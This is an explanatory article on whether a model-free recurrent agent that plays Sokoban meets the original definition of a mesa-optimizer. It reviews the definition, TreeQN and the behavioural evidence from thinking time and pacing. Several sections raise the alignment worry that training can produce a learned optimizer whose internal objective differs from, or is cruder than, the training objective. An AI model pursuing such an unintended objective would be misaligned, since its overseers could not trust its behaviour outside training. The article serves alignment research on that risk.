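# Whether emergent planning in model-free agents meets definitions of mesa-optimization

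## Background: a Sokoban agent trained without a planner

Model-free reinforcement learning trains a program to act by rewarding good results, without giving it a model of its surroundings or a procedure for planning. Some neural networks trained this way still seem to form plans internally and revise them as they act. The best studied is a small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced its design in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, and two later teams trained their own versions and examined what happens inside them. The case is now familiar enough that Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, used it to test AI research agents. They gave the agents one of these networks and asked whether it plans, and the agents recovered about three quarters of the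 published findings.

### Training by reward, with and without a model

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step it receives an observation, picks an action and gets a number, the reward. The rule by which it picks is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counted for less:

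G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here R₀ is the next reward, R₁ is the one after it, and γ is a discount factor, which all three Sokoban teams set to 0.97. A reward thirty steps away therefore counts for about 40% of its full amount. A value function estimates how much future reward follows from a state or an action.

One way to build a capable agent is to give it a model that predicts what each action will lead to and a planner that uses the model. MuZero, a game-playing program, learns a model of its game and searches it with a hand-written procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, to find the action with the best long-run consequences. Other designs have no hand-written planner, but their networks are structured like one, with parts that mirror a search tree or a forward simulation.

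Model-free training supplies none of this. The Sokoban teams used an actor-critic method, in which the network has two outputs: the actor gives a probability for each action, and the critic gives an estimate of the return. After a stretch of play, the training algorithm compares the return that followed an action with the critic's estimate. If things went better than estimated, it changes the network's weights so that the action becomes more probable in that situation, and if they went worse, less probable. In symbols, the change to the weights is proportional to

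(g − v) ∇ log π(a | h)

where g is the return that followed (in practice partly estimated), v is the critic's estimate, and π(a | h) is the probability the network gave to action a after the history of observations h. The gradient ∇ is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more likely. No term in the expression refers to a plan, a model or a search.

"Model-free" describes the training method and leaves open what the network computes. Training might produce a learned heuristic, a fixed rule that maps situations to good actions without comparing alternatives at run time. It might instead produce a network that predicts the consequences of actions and chooses between them, if that earns more reward. Guez and colleagues ask whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that has learned from examples to emulate a planner almost perfectly, just because it contains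 no hand-built look-ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) write that model-free agents by definition lack an *explicit* world model. This wording allows for an implicit one learned during training.

### Sokoban

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls and floor with equal numbers of boxes and targets, four of each in the levels these agents trained on. The agent moves up, down, left or right. If it steps into a square that holds a box, it pushes the box one square in the same direction. If a wall or another box blocks the way, nothing moves. The agent cannot pull boxes. It solves the level when every box is on a target.

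Because the agent can't pull boxes, some pushes are permanent. A box in a corner stays there, since the agent would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. A box against a straight outer wall can only slide along that wall, and if no target lies on that line, the level can't be solved. Two boxes side by side against a wall lock each other in place. Pushing boxes in the wrong order is a subtler mistake, since pushing the first box onto the nearest target can block the only corridor to the others. An agent that always makes the most attractive next push will therefore make some levels unsolvable that it could have solved by looking further ahead, which is why researchers use the game to test planning.

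Sokoban is also PSPACE-complete, which means that it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time. Computer scientists expect that no fast general method exists for such problems. That result concerns boards of any size, however, and an 8×8 board allows only about 38 million arrangements of four indistinguishable boxes and one player, even with no inner walls. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran A*, a standard search algorithm, on levels of this size, and it took between a few seconds and fifteen minutes per level on one processor. A network cannot memorize the answers, because every new layout of walls brings a new set of arrangements.

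The usual reward scheme comes from Racanière, Weber and colleagues (2017), in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Random play almost never solves a level, so a reward for solving alone would give training nothing to work with. They added smaller rewards along the way:

| Event | Reward | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Each time step | −0.1 | encourage quick solutions |
| Pushing a box onto a target | +1 | encourage progress |
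| Pushing a box off a target | −1 | stop the agent from collecting +1 again and again with the same box |
| Solving the level | +10 | make solving worth far more than anything else |

Before discounting, solving a level in thirty moves earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11, and solving it in fifty earns 9. An agent that places three boxes, gets stuck and wanders until the usual limit of 120 steps ends with −9. Training therefore favours short solutions through both the penalty on every step and the discount on the final +10.

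The later teams trained and tested their agents on levels from Boxoban, a collection that Guez and colleagues released. Its "unfiltered" set holds 900,000 training levels. Guez and colleagues limited the "medium" set to levels that a weaker trained network had failed in ten attempts, and the "hard" set to levels that a stronger one had failed. The sets therefore reflect what was difficult for earlier networks of the same family, and a person or a search program may not find the same levels difficult.

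### The DRC agent

The network is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its first part, the encoder, uses convolution to turn the observed board into a grid of numbers. It computes each square's new numbers from the old numbers at that square and its neighbours, using the same small table of weights, called a kernel, at every square.

The network then has three recurrent layers. Each is a ConvLSTM, a convolutional version of a standard memory unit in which learned gates control how much old content to keep and how much new content to write. For every move, the network runs this stack three times. Each run is called a tick, so the network performs nine layers of computation in sequence before the agent acts. Each layer has its own weights and reuses them on every tick of every move. Papers call this version DRC(3,3), where the first number is the number of layers and the second is the number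 of ticks.

Each layer's memory, called its hidden state, is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square. The first number from every square makes up the first channel, the second number makes up the second channel, and so on. Researchers can therefore find what the network stores about a square by looking at the matching position in the hidden state, though some channels are shifted by a square or two. This makes the DRC agent much easier to study than most networks of comparable skill.

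Information mostly travels locally, because the recurrent layers use 3×3 kernels that carry a signal one square per application. It also has two shortcuts: each layer receives a summary of its own state pooled over the whole board, and the last layer's output feeds into the first layer at the next tick. After the third tick, a final block of fully connected layers uses the result to produce the action probabilities and the value estimate. Training uses the value estimate, but the action probabilities are not computed from it.

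The agent's architecture has no search tree or simulator, and no part of it is designed to hold a plan. But its board-shaped memory and local updates suit Sokoban, where everything happens between neighbouring squares. When Guez and colleagues replaced the ConvLSTM layers with ordinary LSTM layers, which lack the spatial layout, the share of unfiltered test levels solved after a billion steps of training fell from 99% to 74%.

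Recurrence makes planning over several moves possible. The whole Sokoban board is visible at every step, so an agent needs no memory to know where the boxes are. A network without recurrence can play well, but it has to compute each move from the board alone and then discards its intermediate results. The DRC agent starts each move with the hidden state from the previous one, so it can keep part of a route to a target, extend it by a few squares, or replace it if it runs into a wall. The architecture permits this, but training could have left the capacity unused or filled the memory with something other than plans.

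### Two trained agents

Most of what researchers know about the DRC agent's internals comes from two networks with the same architecture but different training. Bush and colleagues trained one, and Taufeeque and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI trained the other and released it publicly. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a second FAR.AI paper, analyses the weights of the released network and checks the main results on four more training runs. The networks are easy to confuse because the teams share one member, Adrià Garriga-Alonso.

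| | Agent of Bush and colleagues | FAR.AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | symbolic: one of seven labels for each square | image: one coloured pixel for each square |
| Board | 8×8, no border | 10×10, with a border of wall around an 8×8 playing area |
| Available actions | four moves, or staying put | four moves |
| Penalty per step | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Length of training | 250 million steps | 2.003 billion steps |
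| Unseen unfiltered levels solved | 97.3% | 99.3% |

The FAR.AI network has 1,285,125 parameters, which is very small by current standards. Guez and colleagues reported about two million parameters for their own DRC(3,3), but Taufeeque and colleagues learned from them that the architectures are comparable in size and that some of the printed counts were typographical errors.

The reported step penalty differs between agents. Guez and colleagues state that they follow the reward scheme of Racanière and colleagues, which deducts 0.1 per step, but they give the penalty as 0.01, and Bush and colleagues report the same lower figure. The FAR.AI agent trained with the full 0.1. Over a thirty-move solution, it would lose 3 points, compared with 0.3 at the lower rate, so it had a much stronger incentive to save moves. Anyone claiming that a trained agent gives short solutions more or less weight than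 its reward did therefore has to specify which agent and which reward they mean.

Researchers study these networks by training probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a specific piece of information, such as the direction a box will next move, from the network's activations. A network may contain information it never uses, so researchers also perform interventions, changing activations or weights to see whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted.

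The DRC agent seems to plan, and Taufeeque and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that searches for outputs that score well on its own objective. Whether it is one depends on the definition of the term and on what the network does.

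## What the original definition of a mesa-optimizer requires

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) coined the term "mesa-optimizer". It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies or similar for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A mesa-optimizer is a learned algorithm that is an optimizer in this sense.

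The training process is an optimizer too, since it searches possible settings of a network's weights for ones that do well on the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer. Usually it finds a network that does its task without running a search. If the network does run its own search, it is a second optimizer, produced by the first. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta" because it is one level below the base optimizer. The term applies to the whole network, and they warn readers not to picture a smaller agent inside it.

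The definition splits into five clauses, and a system has to meet all of them. The table below includes examples that fail a clause. The bottle cap and the lookup table come from Hubinger and colleagues, and the others are simple illustrations.

| Clause | Requirement | Something that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | The system itself runs the search | A bottle cap, whose designer did the searching |
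| Search space | It searches among possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies | A lookup table with one stored answer for each input |
| Selection | It looks for elements that score high | A program that lists routes and picks one at random |
| Explicit objective | The system contains a representation of the scoring criterion | A soap film, which settles into a small area but holds no measure of area |
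| Origin | Another optimizer found the algorithm | A chess program that a person wrote by hand |

The DRC agent meets the origin clause because gradient descent selected its weights for the reward they produced. It has no outside planner, so any search it does is internal. The search space, the selection and the objective remain in dispute.

The definition is undemanding in other ways. The system must search for elements that score high, so a search that misses the best one still counts. The definition does not mention a model of the world, and the objective need not differ from the one used in training. But it is stricter than some later summaries. Taufeeque and colleagues, who call the DRC agent a mesa-optimizer in their paper on its weights, describe the concept as "an AI that learns to pursue goals via internal reasoning". That wording omits the search space and the explicit objective,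 so an agent could fit it without meeting the original definition.

### Why the definition concerns internal structure

*Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, by Filan, argues against the simpler approach of defining optimization by its results. Under that approach, a system optimizes a quantity if the quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system were absent or acted randomly. A bottle cap would qualify because it keeps far more water in a bottle than no cap would, yet it is just a rigid object. The person who designed the cap searched through possible tools for holding water, but the cap itself runs no algorithm. Filan credits the example to Abram Demski, and Hubinger and colleagues adopted it.

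Filan did not find the bottle cap example wholly convincing, since one could reply that a bottle cap is easier to describe as a rigid object than as an optimizer. His other example is his liver, which is too complicated for that reply to work. Without his liver he would die and earn nothing, and it is hard to think of anything it could do differently that would make him much richer. Yet it seems wrong to call the liver an optimizer of his bank balance.

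The same reasoning applies to Sokoban. The DRC agent solves 99% of unseen levels, which shows that training optimized it to solve levels, but not that it optimizes anything while it plays, however much foresight the levels seem to require.

Hubinger gave two further reasons when Filan interviewed him on the podcast AXRP (2021). First, two networks can behave identically throughout training even though one searches for ways to achieve an objective and the other applies a collection of heuristics. The two may then behave very differently in new situations. Second, he wanted to ask how likely training is to produce an optimizer. When several networks score equally well in training, which one results depends on the training method's inductive biases, meaning its tendencies to produce some kinds of network over others. Those biases act on the internals, so answering his question requires knowing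 what an optimizer looks like inside.

Filan objected that a behavioural definition might be easier to work with, because gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour and researchers could say little about what happens inside networks. Hubinger agreed with both premises. He had no idea how often trained networks were mesa-optimizers under his definition, because nobody could check their internals for search, but he guessed that most were not. The DRC agent is a useful test case because researchers can now do much of that checking.

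### Base, mesa- and behavioural objectives

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish three objectives. The base objective is the criterion the base optimizer uses to choose among networks, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return. The mesa-objective is the criterion a mesa-optimizer uses to choose among its possible outputs. They summarize the relation between the two as a pair of nested maximizations:

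θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ is the network's weights and π_θ is the policy it follows with those weights. Training selects the weights by the resulting policy's score on the base objective, and the network selects the policy by how well it scores on the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective affects the upper line only through the policy, so training never checks it directly and can produce any mesa-objective that leads to good play on the training levels. The formula idealizes by assuming that the network finds the best policy for its mesa-objective, which the definition does not require.

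A system's behavioural objective is what it appears to be optimizing. Formally, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover by inferring a reward function from the system's behaviour. Every system has one, even a brick, because one can always write down an objective that gives 1 for doing exactly what the system does and 0 for anything else. That objective is useless for prediction, but other systems without internal search have informative behavioural objectives. Hubinger's example on AXRP was OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2 at a professional level. It clearly plays as if to win, but he guessed that inside it was mostly heuristics, with no coherent objective of its own.

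The DRC agent's play makes its behavioural objective easy to see: it is something like getting the boxes onto the targets in few moves. But its play doesn't establish whether the agent has a mesa-objective, or what that objective would be. If it has one, it could be cruder than the behaviour suggests, or could leave out the number of moves.

### TreeQN, an optimizer by design

To show what a neural network that meets the definition might look like, Hubinger and colleagues point to TreeQN, which Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017) introduced in *TreeQN and ATreeC*. TreeQN estimates how good each available action is by looking ahead. It first encodes the observation as a vector. For each action, a learned transition function predicts the vector that would come next, and a learned reward function predicts the immediate reward. The network repeats this from every predicted vector until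 it has a tree of all action sequences up to a fixed depth. With four actions and a depth of three, that makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 sequences. A learned value function scores the predicted states, and the network passes the scores back up the tree. In its simplest form the rule is

Q(z, a) = r(z, a) + γ max Q(z′, a′)

where z is the current vector, r the predicted reward for action a, z′ the predicted next vector, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. At the bottom of the tree, the value estimate for z′ takes the place of the maximum. The working version uses a weighted average that favours high scores, so that training can adjust every branch.

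TreeQN clearly meets the disputed clauses. It searches over action sequences, and identifiable parts of it score them. But programmers built in the search, and training determined only the transition, reward and value functions. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that an ordinary network with enough capacity could learn a similar algorithm without a tree in its architecture, and the DRC agent may be an example.

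Farquhar and colleagues tested TreeQN on a box-pushing game inspired by Sokoban. Versions with a tree depth of two or three learned faster and reached higher final scores than a version with a depth of one. However, the trained agents often did not go on to take the actions on the highest-scoring branches of their trees. Training the predicted vectors to match the encodings of the states that actually followed brought no benefit. The researchers note that one can also regard TreeQN as a model-free network with an unusual structure. So even when a network has components labelled "value" and "transition", those components may not compute what their labels suggest. The same may be true of parts of the DRC agent that researchers label after training.

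### Search at run time or heuristics from training

Hubinger and colleagues contrast a mesa-optimizer with a network of highly tuned heuristics. They compare the two by where the work of optimization takes place, and they measure that work in bits. An optimizer does one bit of work each time it halves the set of policies still under consideration. Guaranteeing a given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits, because enough bad policies have to be ruled out. The base optimizer can do this work in advance by tuning the network, or the network can do it at run time by searching for good actions.

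A toy model describes the trade-off. Suppose that an environment has N different instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. The base optimizer has P bits to spend. It costs f(x) bits to build a network that can do x bits of search at run time, and whatever remains goes into tuning. The tuning has to be divided among all N instances, but the network can apply its whole search to whichever instance it faces. The best amount of run-time search is therefore

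x* = argmax over x of (P − f(x))/N + x

with the condition that f(x) cannot exceed P.

As an invented example, let P = 1000 and f(x) = 10x², so that each additional bit of run-time search takes more to build than the one before. The total for each instance is then (1000 − 10x²)/N + x. Its slope is 1 − 20x/N, which is zero at x = N/20. Since 10x² cannot exceed 1000, x can be at most 10.

| Instances (N) | Best x | Bits spent on building search | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total with no run-time search |
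|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 99.75 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 100 | 5 | 250 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 1000 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1000 | 10 | 1000 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

With ten instances, run-time search adds almost nothing, and nearly all the optimization should happen in training. With a hundred, it is worth using a quarter of the budget to build a searcher. With two hundred or more, the whole budget goes into search. The general pattern does not depend on these numbers. Greater diversity reduces the benefit of tuning, while a bit of run-time search keeps its full value in every instance.

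Hubinger and colleagues call several of the model's simplifying assumptions questionable. The value of N depends on how one divides an environment into instances. The effort needed to build a searcher may vary with the environment. A network's limited computing power at run time also puts a ceiling on x.

The assumption that each instance needs a completely different policy is the one that fits Sokoban worst, so it would be wrong to set N to the number of training levels. Some knowledge helps on every level, such as not to push boxes into corners that hold no target, or where to stand to push a box left. Tuning effort spent on it doesn't have to be divided among levels. Run-time search would mainly help with what changes from level to level, such as the route each box should take and the order in which to place the boxes. The model gives a reason to expect some search in a Sokoban agent,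 but it doesn't predict how much, and a mixture of search and heuristics would fit it just as well.

### The predicted conditions and the Sokoban setting

Hubinger and colleagues also listed features of tasks and training methods that they expected to make mesa-optimizers more or less likely. They offered these as hypotheses, without experimental evidence.

| Feature | Predicted effect | Sokoban and the DRC agent |
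|---|---|---|
| Diverse, branching task | Favours | New layout in every level, with the same rules throughout |
| Pressure for a compressed policy | Favours | About 1.3 million parameters for 900,000 levels; the same kernels at every square |
| Recurrence and memory | Favours | Hidden state passes from tick to tick and from move to move |
| Penalty on computing time | Disfavours | No charge within a move, but each extra move costs reward |
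| Built-in search | Disfavours | None |

The compression argument is that training methods tend to favour simple solutions, and a search procedure can be a very short description of a complicated policy. Even for a single maze, if it is long enough, a list of every turn takes more space than a general method for finding paths. Hubinger and colleagues mention weight penalties and weight-sharing architectures as sources of pressure towards simplicity. Convolution gives the DRC agent plenty of weight-sharing. Weight penalties hardly matter here, because Taufeeque and colleagues used a very small one when they trained the FAR.AI agent and believed that it had essentially no effect.

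Memory gives a search more time to finish. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a network without recurrence, which had 3.07 million parameters, more than twice as many as the DRC agent. It solved 97.9% of the unfiltered test levels, compared with 99.3% for the DRC agent, and 59.4% of the medium levels, compared with 76.6%. The two networks differ in more than recurrence, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much memory matters in Sokoban. The results suggest that a fixed sequence of layers is enough for most ordinary levels, and that carrying computation over from one move to the next helps most on the hard ones.

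Computing time is the mixed case. A penalty on it should favor heuristics that the base optimizer prepares during training. The DRC agent isn't penalized for computation within a move, but it is limited to three ticks per move. To compute for longer, it has to make moves that don't advance the puzzle, and each of those reduces its reward. This is a mild time penalty, heavier for the FAR.AI agent than for Bush and colleagues' agent.

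Another of their conditions is reachability. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it can find a search algorithm only if partial versions of that algorithm already increase reward. This could be a serious obstacle for an algorithm that works only when complete. It seems to be less of an obstacle in Sokoban, since a network that looks two squares ahead along a box's path should do slightly better than one that looks one square ahead.

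The DRC agent's setting favours mesa-optimization, partly by design. Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and thought that producing it in a system of that time would probably take an artificial setup. By then, Guez and colleagues had deliberately given the DRC enough capacity to learn powerful planning procedures. If the DRC agent is a mesa-optimizer, it will show that model-free training can produce one when researchers choose an architecture and a task that suit planning. It would be weaker evidence about networks not designed for planning.

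### What the definition leaves open

The definition sets no minimum number of alternatives. It can't require a system to hold several complete candidates at once, because Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as an optimizer, and gradient descent keeps one set of weights and repeatedly improves it. They also explicitly allow local hill-climbing as a means of search. But they say that image classifiers in general do not perform optimization, although a typical classifier scores each possible label and outputs the one with the highest score. Read literally, the definition seems to cover selecting from a space of outputs in this way. They evidently require more than a final comparison of scores, but they don't specify what in the definition.

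This gap leaves it unclear whether the DRC agent counts as an optimizer. The agent computes a probability for each available move, but if choosing among those moves were enough, almost every policy network would be an optimizer. If the agent improves a plan step by step, it looks much more like gradient descent, provided that something in the network serves as the objective being improved.

Partial plans should count as part of the search space. "Risks from Learned Optimization" leaves that space open with the phrase "or similar", and its own example, TreeQN, scores sequences of a few actions that rarely reach the end of a game. The definition of search in Taufeeque and colleagues' first study of the agent also allows partial plans, but it requires several competing ones.

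It is also unclear how much of a system's behaviour has to come from search. Filan raised this on AXRP by describing his own habits: he jumps at loud noises, keeps appointments he made earlier, and only occasionally thinks through his options. Hubinger replied that searching before every movement would be far too inefficient, and that people are still mesa-optimizers "of a form", though not his first choice of example. By that standard, an agent that plans at the start of a level and then mostly carries out the plan could qualify.

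"Explicitly represented" is the hardest phrase to interpret. In the same interview, Filan described a maze program with a variable called my_utility, which favours long paths, and another called my_maximizer, which a bad programmer has set to a function that minimizes. The program therefore finds the shortest path. Hubinger answered that its mesa-objective is the negative of my_utility, because that is what the program maximizes. The objective therefore depends on how the program uses a number to select a path, regardless of the number's label.

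A system with a separate component that takes a candidate and returns a score, as in TreeQN, clearly represents its objective explicitly. Another system might favour short paths merely because they finish forming sooner, with nothing inside it that measures length. That preference is implicit in how the system works, and the word "explicitly" seems to exclude it. An intermediate case is a system whose activations track how promising a candidate is and affect which one is chosen, although no separate component computes them and they may leave out part of what the behaviour favours. The glossary of *Risks from Learned Optimization* uses "internally-represented" instead of "explicitly represented", which would admit more of these intermediate cases.

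Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer. They write that this, together with the difficulty of interpreting neural networks, would make it hard to tell whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer. In a later review of his own post, Filan wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed a definition that refers to a system's mechanism and avoids his counterexamples.

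*Risks from Learned Optimization* explains in a footnote that its main concern is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. It assumes that a system that searches has enough structure for one to expect coherent objectives, but concedes that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. If search is unnecessary, a network of heuristics could pursue the wrong goal as persistently as a mesa-optimizer and still fail the definition. A network could also search through the next few pushes of a box and meet every clause of the definition, yet, if search is insufficient, have no objective that would remain coherent outside the puzzles it trained on.

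## Behavioural evidence: the agent does better with more time to think

The early case that the DRC agent plans rested entirely on how it plays. Guez and colleagues called their approach "behaviourist" because they did not want to define planning by an agent's inner workings. They said a planning agent should generalize to situations it has never met, learn from relatively little data, and do better with more time to compute. In 2024, researchers at FAR.AI studied the last of these abilities, at first also without looking inside the network.

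### The 2019 results

Guez and colleagues trained the DRC and six other kinds of network on unfiltered Sokoban levels, then tested them on levels that were not in the training set.

| Network | Design | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Recurrent, with a board-shaped memory | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Deep convolutional network, no recurrence | 14% | 96% |
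| CNN | Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Rolls a learned model forward and uses the results | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM(3,3) | Recurrent, without the board layout | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Actor-critic version of TreeQN, with the same search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Layers that mirror a classical planning algorithm | 12% | 56% |

Solve rates are a poor guide to whether a network searches. The two networks that most closely copy a planning algorithm solved the fewest levels. One of them, ATreeC, searches by design and failed on 43% of the levels, while a ResNet with nothing resembling a planner in its architecture failed on 4%.

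To test data efficiency, the researchers restricted training to 10,000 levels. The DRC(3,3)'s success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on test levels than on training levels, compared with 33.5 points lower for the DRC(1,1), a smaller version with one layer and one tick per move. So the larger network had learned something general from a small sample. But it also generalized better when both networks learned by copying an expert's moves, without any reward, so at least part of its advantage seems to come from an architecture that suits the puzzle.

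The networks, which had trained on levels with four boxes, were also tested with seven. The DRC(3,3) lost 3.5 points and the DRC(1,1) lost 18.5, while I2A had lost 34 in the same test. Some of this robustness comes from the DRC's architecture, which applies the same kernels at every square and so treats a fifth box just as it treats the other four. But seven boxes get in each other's way more often than four do, and a rule that handled each box separately would probably have lost more than 3.5 points.

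The strongest evidence comes from the third test, in which Guez and colleagues forced trained networks to do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of each level while the recurrent layers kept running. The DRC networks solved about 5 percentage points more of the medium levels. The board and the weights do not change during these steps, so the improvement must come from the extra computation. An ordinary LSTM did not improve, so recurrence does not automatically provide this benefit.

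### What six extra steps change

Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) repeated the experiment on 50,000 medium levels in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, the first version of FAR.AI's study. Their agent cannot stay put, so they fed it the first observation several times before letting it act. The solve rate rose from 76.6% to 81.3%. Taufeeque and colleagues later attributed this gain to ten repetitions, but in the original measurements the solve rate peaks at six and then levels off or falls slightly. Each repetition adds three ticks, so at the peak the network runs 21 ticks before its first move instead of three. Bush and colleagues found that up to five thinking steps also helped their own agent, on both medium and hard levels.

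Extra thinking time improved the agent's results overall but made them worse on some levels. With six thinking steps, the agent newly solved 6.87% of all levels and newly failed 2.23%. This means it solved about three in ten of the levels it had previously failed, and failed about 3% of those it had previously solved. It also earned a better return on 19% of levels by solving them faster, and a worse return on 5% by solving them more slowly. On half of all levels, it solved the puzzle with the same return as before.

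Levels that the agent needed more thinking steps to solve tended to have longer optimal solutions, as one would expect if it uses the extra time to work out longer plans. The number of positions the A* search program had to examine was a much weaker predictor of how many thinking steps the agent needed. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that the network uses different heuristics from their A* program, so a level can be hard for one and easy for the other.

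### Greedy play and irreversible mistakes

In one of the rescued levels, the agent without thinking time first pushes a nearby box one square to the right. It then goes back for a second box, but by then a third can no longer reach its target, so the level is lost. With six thinking steps, the agent deals with the second box first and solves the level.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues looked for the same pattern in all the levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps and failed with none. On these levels, thinking time made the agent slower to place its first three boxes, though it made the agent faster across the full set of levels. This fits the idea that the agent is greedy by default, meaning that it finds a quick solution for some of the boxes and carries it out, sometimes blocking the rest. They also report that the agent placed the fourth box sooner with thinking time, but this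 comparison is weaker because without thinking time the agent never had all four boxes on targets at once in these levels.

Greed of this kind can be a sensible response to the reward. At a penalty of 0.1 per step, waiting for six steps reduces the return by 0.6. Getting stuck with three boxes placed, instead of solving the level in thirty moves, reduces it by about 20 before discounting. The finished agent fails only 0.7% of ordinary levels, so even if waiting rescued all of them, the average gain would be 0.14 per level, less than a quarter of the penalty for waiting. On medium levels, a net rescue rate of 4.64% gives an average gain of 0.93, which exceeds the penalty, at least before discounting. The best policy would be to wait only on levels that look dangerous, but an agent that cannot always recognize them will rush into some traps.

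But the step penalty can't be the whole explanation. Bush and colleagues' agent had a step penalty a tenth as large and still solved more levels with forced thinking time. Discounting may explain some of the haste, since a delay of six steps shrinks every later reward by about 17%. The agent may also be imperfect at judging when it needs more time.

### Pacing

The DRC agent sometimes walks around without touching a box and ends up where it started. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call this "pacing". They suspected that it gives the agent more time to compute, which would explain why training did not remove the behaviour even though it reduces reward.

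Most of the agent's cycles, meaning sequences of moves that return the game to an earlier state, began within the first five steps of a level, when the network has had the least time to compute. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of these early cycles. In one level, the agent without thinking time wandered up and down the board several times before solving the puzzle, but with thinking time it went straight to the first box and played the same solution.

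Cycles also occur later in a level. The researchers found 13,702 on the medium levels and replaced each cycle of N moves with N thinking steps, during which the agent stood still. In 82.39% of cases, the agent did not begin a new cycle in the next N steps. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), FAR.AI's blog post on the study, describes this as 82.39% of cycles disappearing, but the experiment removes every original cycle. A more informative result is that on at least 60% of levels, the agent then passed through exactly the same states for at least thirty steps, the median solution length in the training set, whether it had walked the cycle or stood still. In those cases, walking the cycle only gave the agent more time.

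Garriga-Alonso and colleagues conclude that the network seems to use pacing deliberately. A less ambitious reading also fits the data. The agent may wander because its plan has not settled yet, and stop once it has. The expanded version of their study describes a level with two equally good routes, in which the agent took three steps to the right, came back and went left, which looks like indecision. Forced thinking time would reduce this kind of wandering just as it would reduce deliberate pacing. On both readings, useful computation continues while the agent walks.

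### How the effect changes during training

The gain from thinking time appears early in training. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested copies of the network saved at different stages and compared their solve rates with eight thinking steps and with none. The effect was already strong by 70 million training steps, about 3.5% of the way through. It then kept growing on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones.

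They offer two speculative explanations for why extra thinking time helps less later in training. One is that training improves the network's heuristics, so fewer levels need extra computation. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' trade-off between tuning during training and search at run time. The other is that the network gets better at pacing when it needs time, so the forced thinking steps replace time it would have taken anyway. In that case, the smaller effect would not mean that the network plans less, because the experiment measures only the gain from forced thinking steps.

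### Where the agent breaks down

The expanded study also tested the agent on levels unlike those in training. The network's final layers fit only the 10×10 boards used in training, so for larger boards the researchers read the next move from the recurrent layers.

In one family of levels, the agent must push boxes from left to right through vertical zig-zag lanes. It solved these levels up to 15×15, with five lanes, and failed on all larger ones, where it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but did not find the rest of the route. Adding lanes lengthens the path but adds no new kind of difficulty, so a general path-finding procedure with enough time should solve the larger levels. The agent's method evidently has a limited range, although Taufeeque and colleagues later got it to solve a 40×40 level by strengthening certain weights.

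The agent's results varied widely on puzzles made by people. It solved 87% of a collection designed for children, 31% of a popular collection called Microban and none of the fifty levels in a set named "Sokoban". On most collections, it did slightly better with two to four thinking steps and gained nothing from more. One level needed 128 thinking steps, but the agent solved another with up to 16 and failed with 32 or more. The network therefore isn't running a search that remembers its best solution so far, because such a search never gets worse by running longer. In a further level, the agent kept trying to put two boxes onto the same target.

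The agent could still be an optimizer despite these failures, because the definition allows a search to be short-sighted or unreliable. But a set of heuristics tuned to small boards could also fail in the same cases.

### The announcement and the deeper-network objection

When FAR.AI announced the network to alignment researchers in July 2024, its team wrote that there had been little empirical work on mesa-optimizers, partly because the field had no "clear-cut example of a mesa-optimizer" to study. They said it now had one. One of them was more cautious in the comments, where he agreed that the network was a very good candidate but said it remained to be seen how good.

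A reader asked what evidence there was that the network used its extra time to search. It might instead use the time to extract more complex features from the board, as a deeper network without recurrence would. The reader pointed out that it would then lack the internal search that the definition requires.

In one sense, extra thinking steps do just make the network deeper. Before the first move, the recurrent network repeatedly applies the same three layers to the same board. With six thinking steps, it applies them 21 times, which makes 63 layers in sequence. A 63-layer feedforward network built from 21 copies of those weights would do exactly the same computation and choose the same first move, so no test of that move could distinguish the two networks.

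Even if extra thinking time only makes the network deeper, the agent may still be searching, because a feedforward network can search too. TreeQN, for example, searches in a single pass through a fixed sequence of layers. To tell whether the agent searches, we need to know whether its layers generate possible plans and select among them or recognize features that point directly to a good move.

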